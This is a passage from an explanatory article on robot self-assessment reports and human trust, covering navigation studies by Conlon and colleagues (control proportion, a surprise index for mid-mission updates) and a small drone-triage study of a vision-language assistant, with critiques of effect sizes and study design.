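Before some missions, participants saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The software based the confidence level on an outcome assessment using 100 simulations for one group and chose it at random for another. Everyone also completed missions without a report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that drove well and others one that made half of its moves at random.

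Each mission started with 5 points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each manual move, so 30 manual moves lost as many points as an abort. If we ignore the deductions for manual moves, aborting was worthwhile only when the chance of failure was above 60%.

People failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate (Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1), but their test result implies about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more often when they had a report, so they may have avoided some failures by abandoning missions, which can still be the right decision if the robot would otherwise have failed.

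### What switching reveals about trust

Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each set of four missions. Genuine reports didn't significantly raise their ratings of the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). Ratings on the same questionnaire differed by about one standard deviation depending on how well the robot drove. Participants may have rated the driving and paid little attention to the quality of the reports.

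Conlon and colleagues also measured who was in control:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5. It is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. Participants took over much more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "good" or "very good" ones.

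Control proportion can be a better measure of trust than the questionnaire because it shows whether trust varies from one mission to the next and records what people do when their own points are at stake. In an invented example, Ann lets the robot make 90% of the moves after good reports and 10% after bad ones, while Ben lets it make half of the moves every time. If each has two good reports and two bad ones, both might give the robot a middling trust rating afterwards. But Ann's control proportion changes from 0.8 after good reports to −0.8 after bad ones, while Ben's stays at 0.

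Switching measures reliance, which can also depend on the cost of manual moves and on the debris. It doesn't show whether that reliance is justified. Participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, much as people in the puzzle experiment reacted to badly placed hedges. Researchers therefore need to compare switching with how well the robot would have done on its own.

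A second 2022 paper, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, does report increased trust, along with better performance and better-informed choices of control mode, in an online navigation study.

### Updating the report during a mission

A report made before the mission can quickly become outdated, for instance if debris falls across the route. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, combine a fast check with a slow reassessment. Once a second, the software compares the robot's position with the range of positions its simulations predicted by calculating the surprise index, the probability of a position less likely than the observed one. If the index falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the mission again and updates the report.

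Suppose the simulations predict that the robot will be 10 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of one metre. If it has reached only 9 metres, the surprise index is 0.32, and if it has reached only 8, the index is 0.05. A threshold of 0.25 would trigger a new assessment at 8 metres but not at 9.

In simulated drives, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of difficult ground, 0.16 when it didn't, and 0.08 when an unknown wall blocked the path. The check can also show that a mission has become easier, so the supervisor can leave more of it to the robot.

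The reassessment is much less practical than the check. The check took 0.003 seconds, but each reassessment took about 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. The robot had only 60 seconds of driving time to reach its goal, and that limit didn't include time spent on reassessments. A supervisor should probably get an immediate alert when conditions differ from the prediction, and the new score later. Ten simulations are also very few. Even if the robot arrives on time in all of them, the true chance of a late arrival could be as high as 26%.

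The evidence that updates during a mission help people is weaker than the evidence for reports before it. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, hypothesized that updates would improve operators' decisions and reduce their workload. The 2024 paper includes a demonstration with a human supervisor but no controlled comparison. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people did other tasks while working with a real ground robot that updated its predictions. That is a suitable test, since people should be able to tell from a useful report when they can safely look away, but the project page gives no results.

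### Lower workload in a drone-triage study

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues, July 2026) measured operators' impressions of an AI assistant instead of their decisions. Seven people monitored a simulated drone that collected information about casualties. They did this for about five minutes with standard screens, and also with a vision-language model that interpreted the mission and suggested what to do.

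| Average rating (1–5) | Standard screens | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |
| Trust in the assistant | – | 4.64 |
| Clarity of its messages | – | 4.50 |

Ratings of mental demand fell by a total of six points across the seven participants, and Saha and colleagues urge caution. Practice could explain part of the improvement if participants used the standard screens first.

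A larger group would make these averages more precise, but they still wouldn't show whether anyone caught an error, because the study reports no measure of task performance or error detection. If the assistant wrongly stated that a sector had no casualties, an operator who believed it would have one less video feed to check. The mistake would reduce workload, and trust could stay high until somebody found the casualty. The trust questions covered whether the assistant felt reliable and predictable, which participants could hardly judge after five minutes unless they knew when it was wrong.

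A follow-up study could plant a few false summaries among many correct ones, such as "no casualties" for a sector where the video shows a casualty. Operators would work with and without a confidence report, and researchers would count how many false summaries the operators corrected and how many correct ones they checked needlessly.
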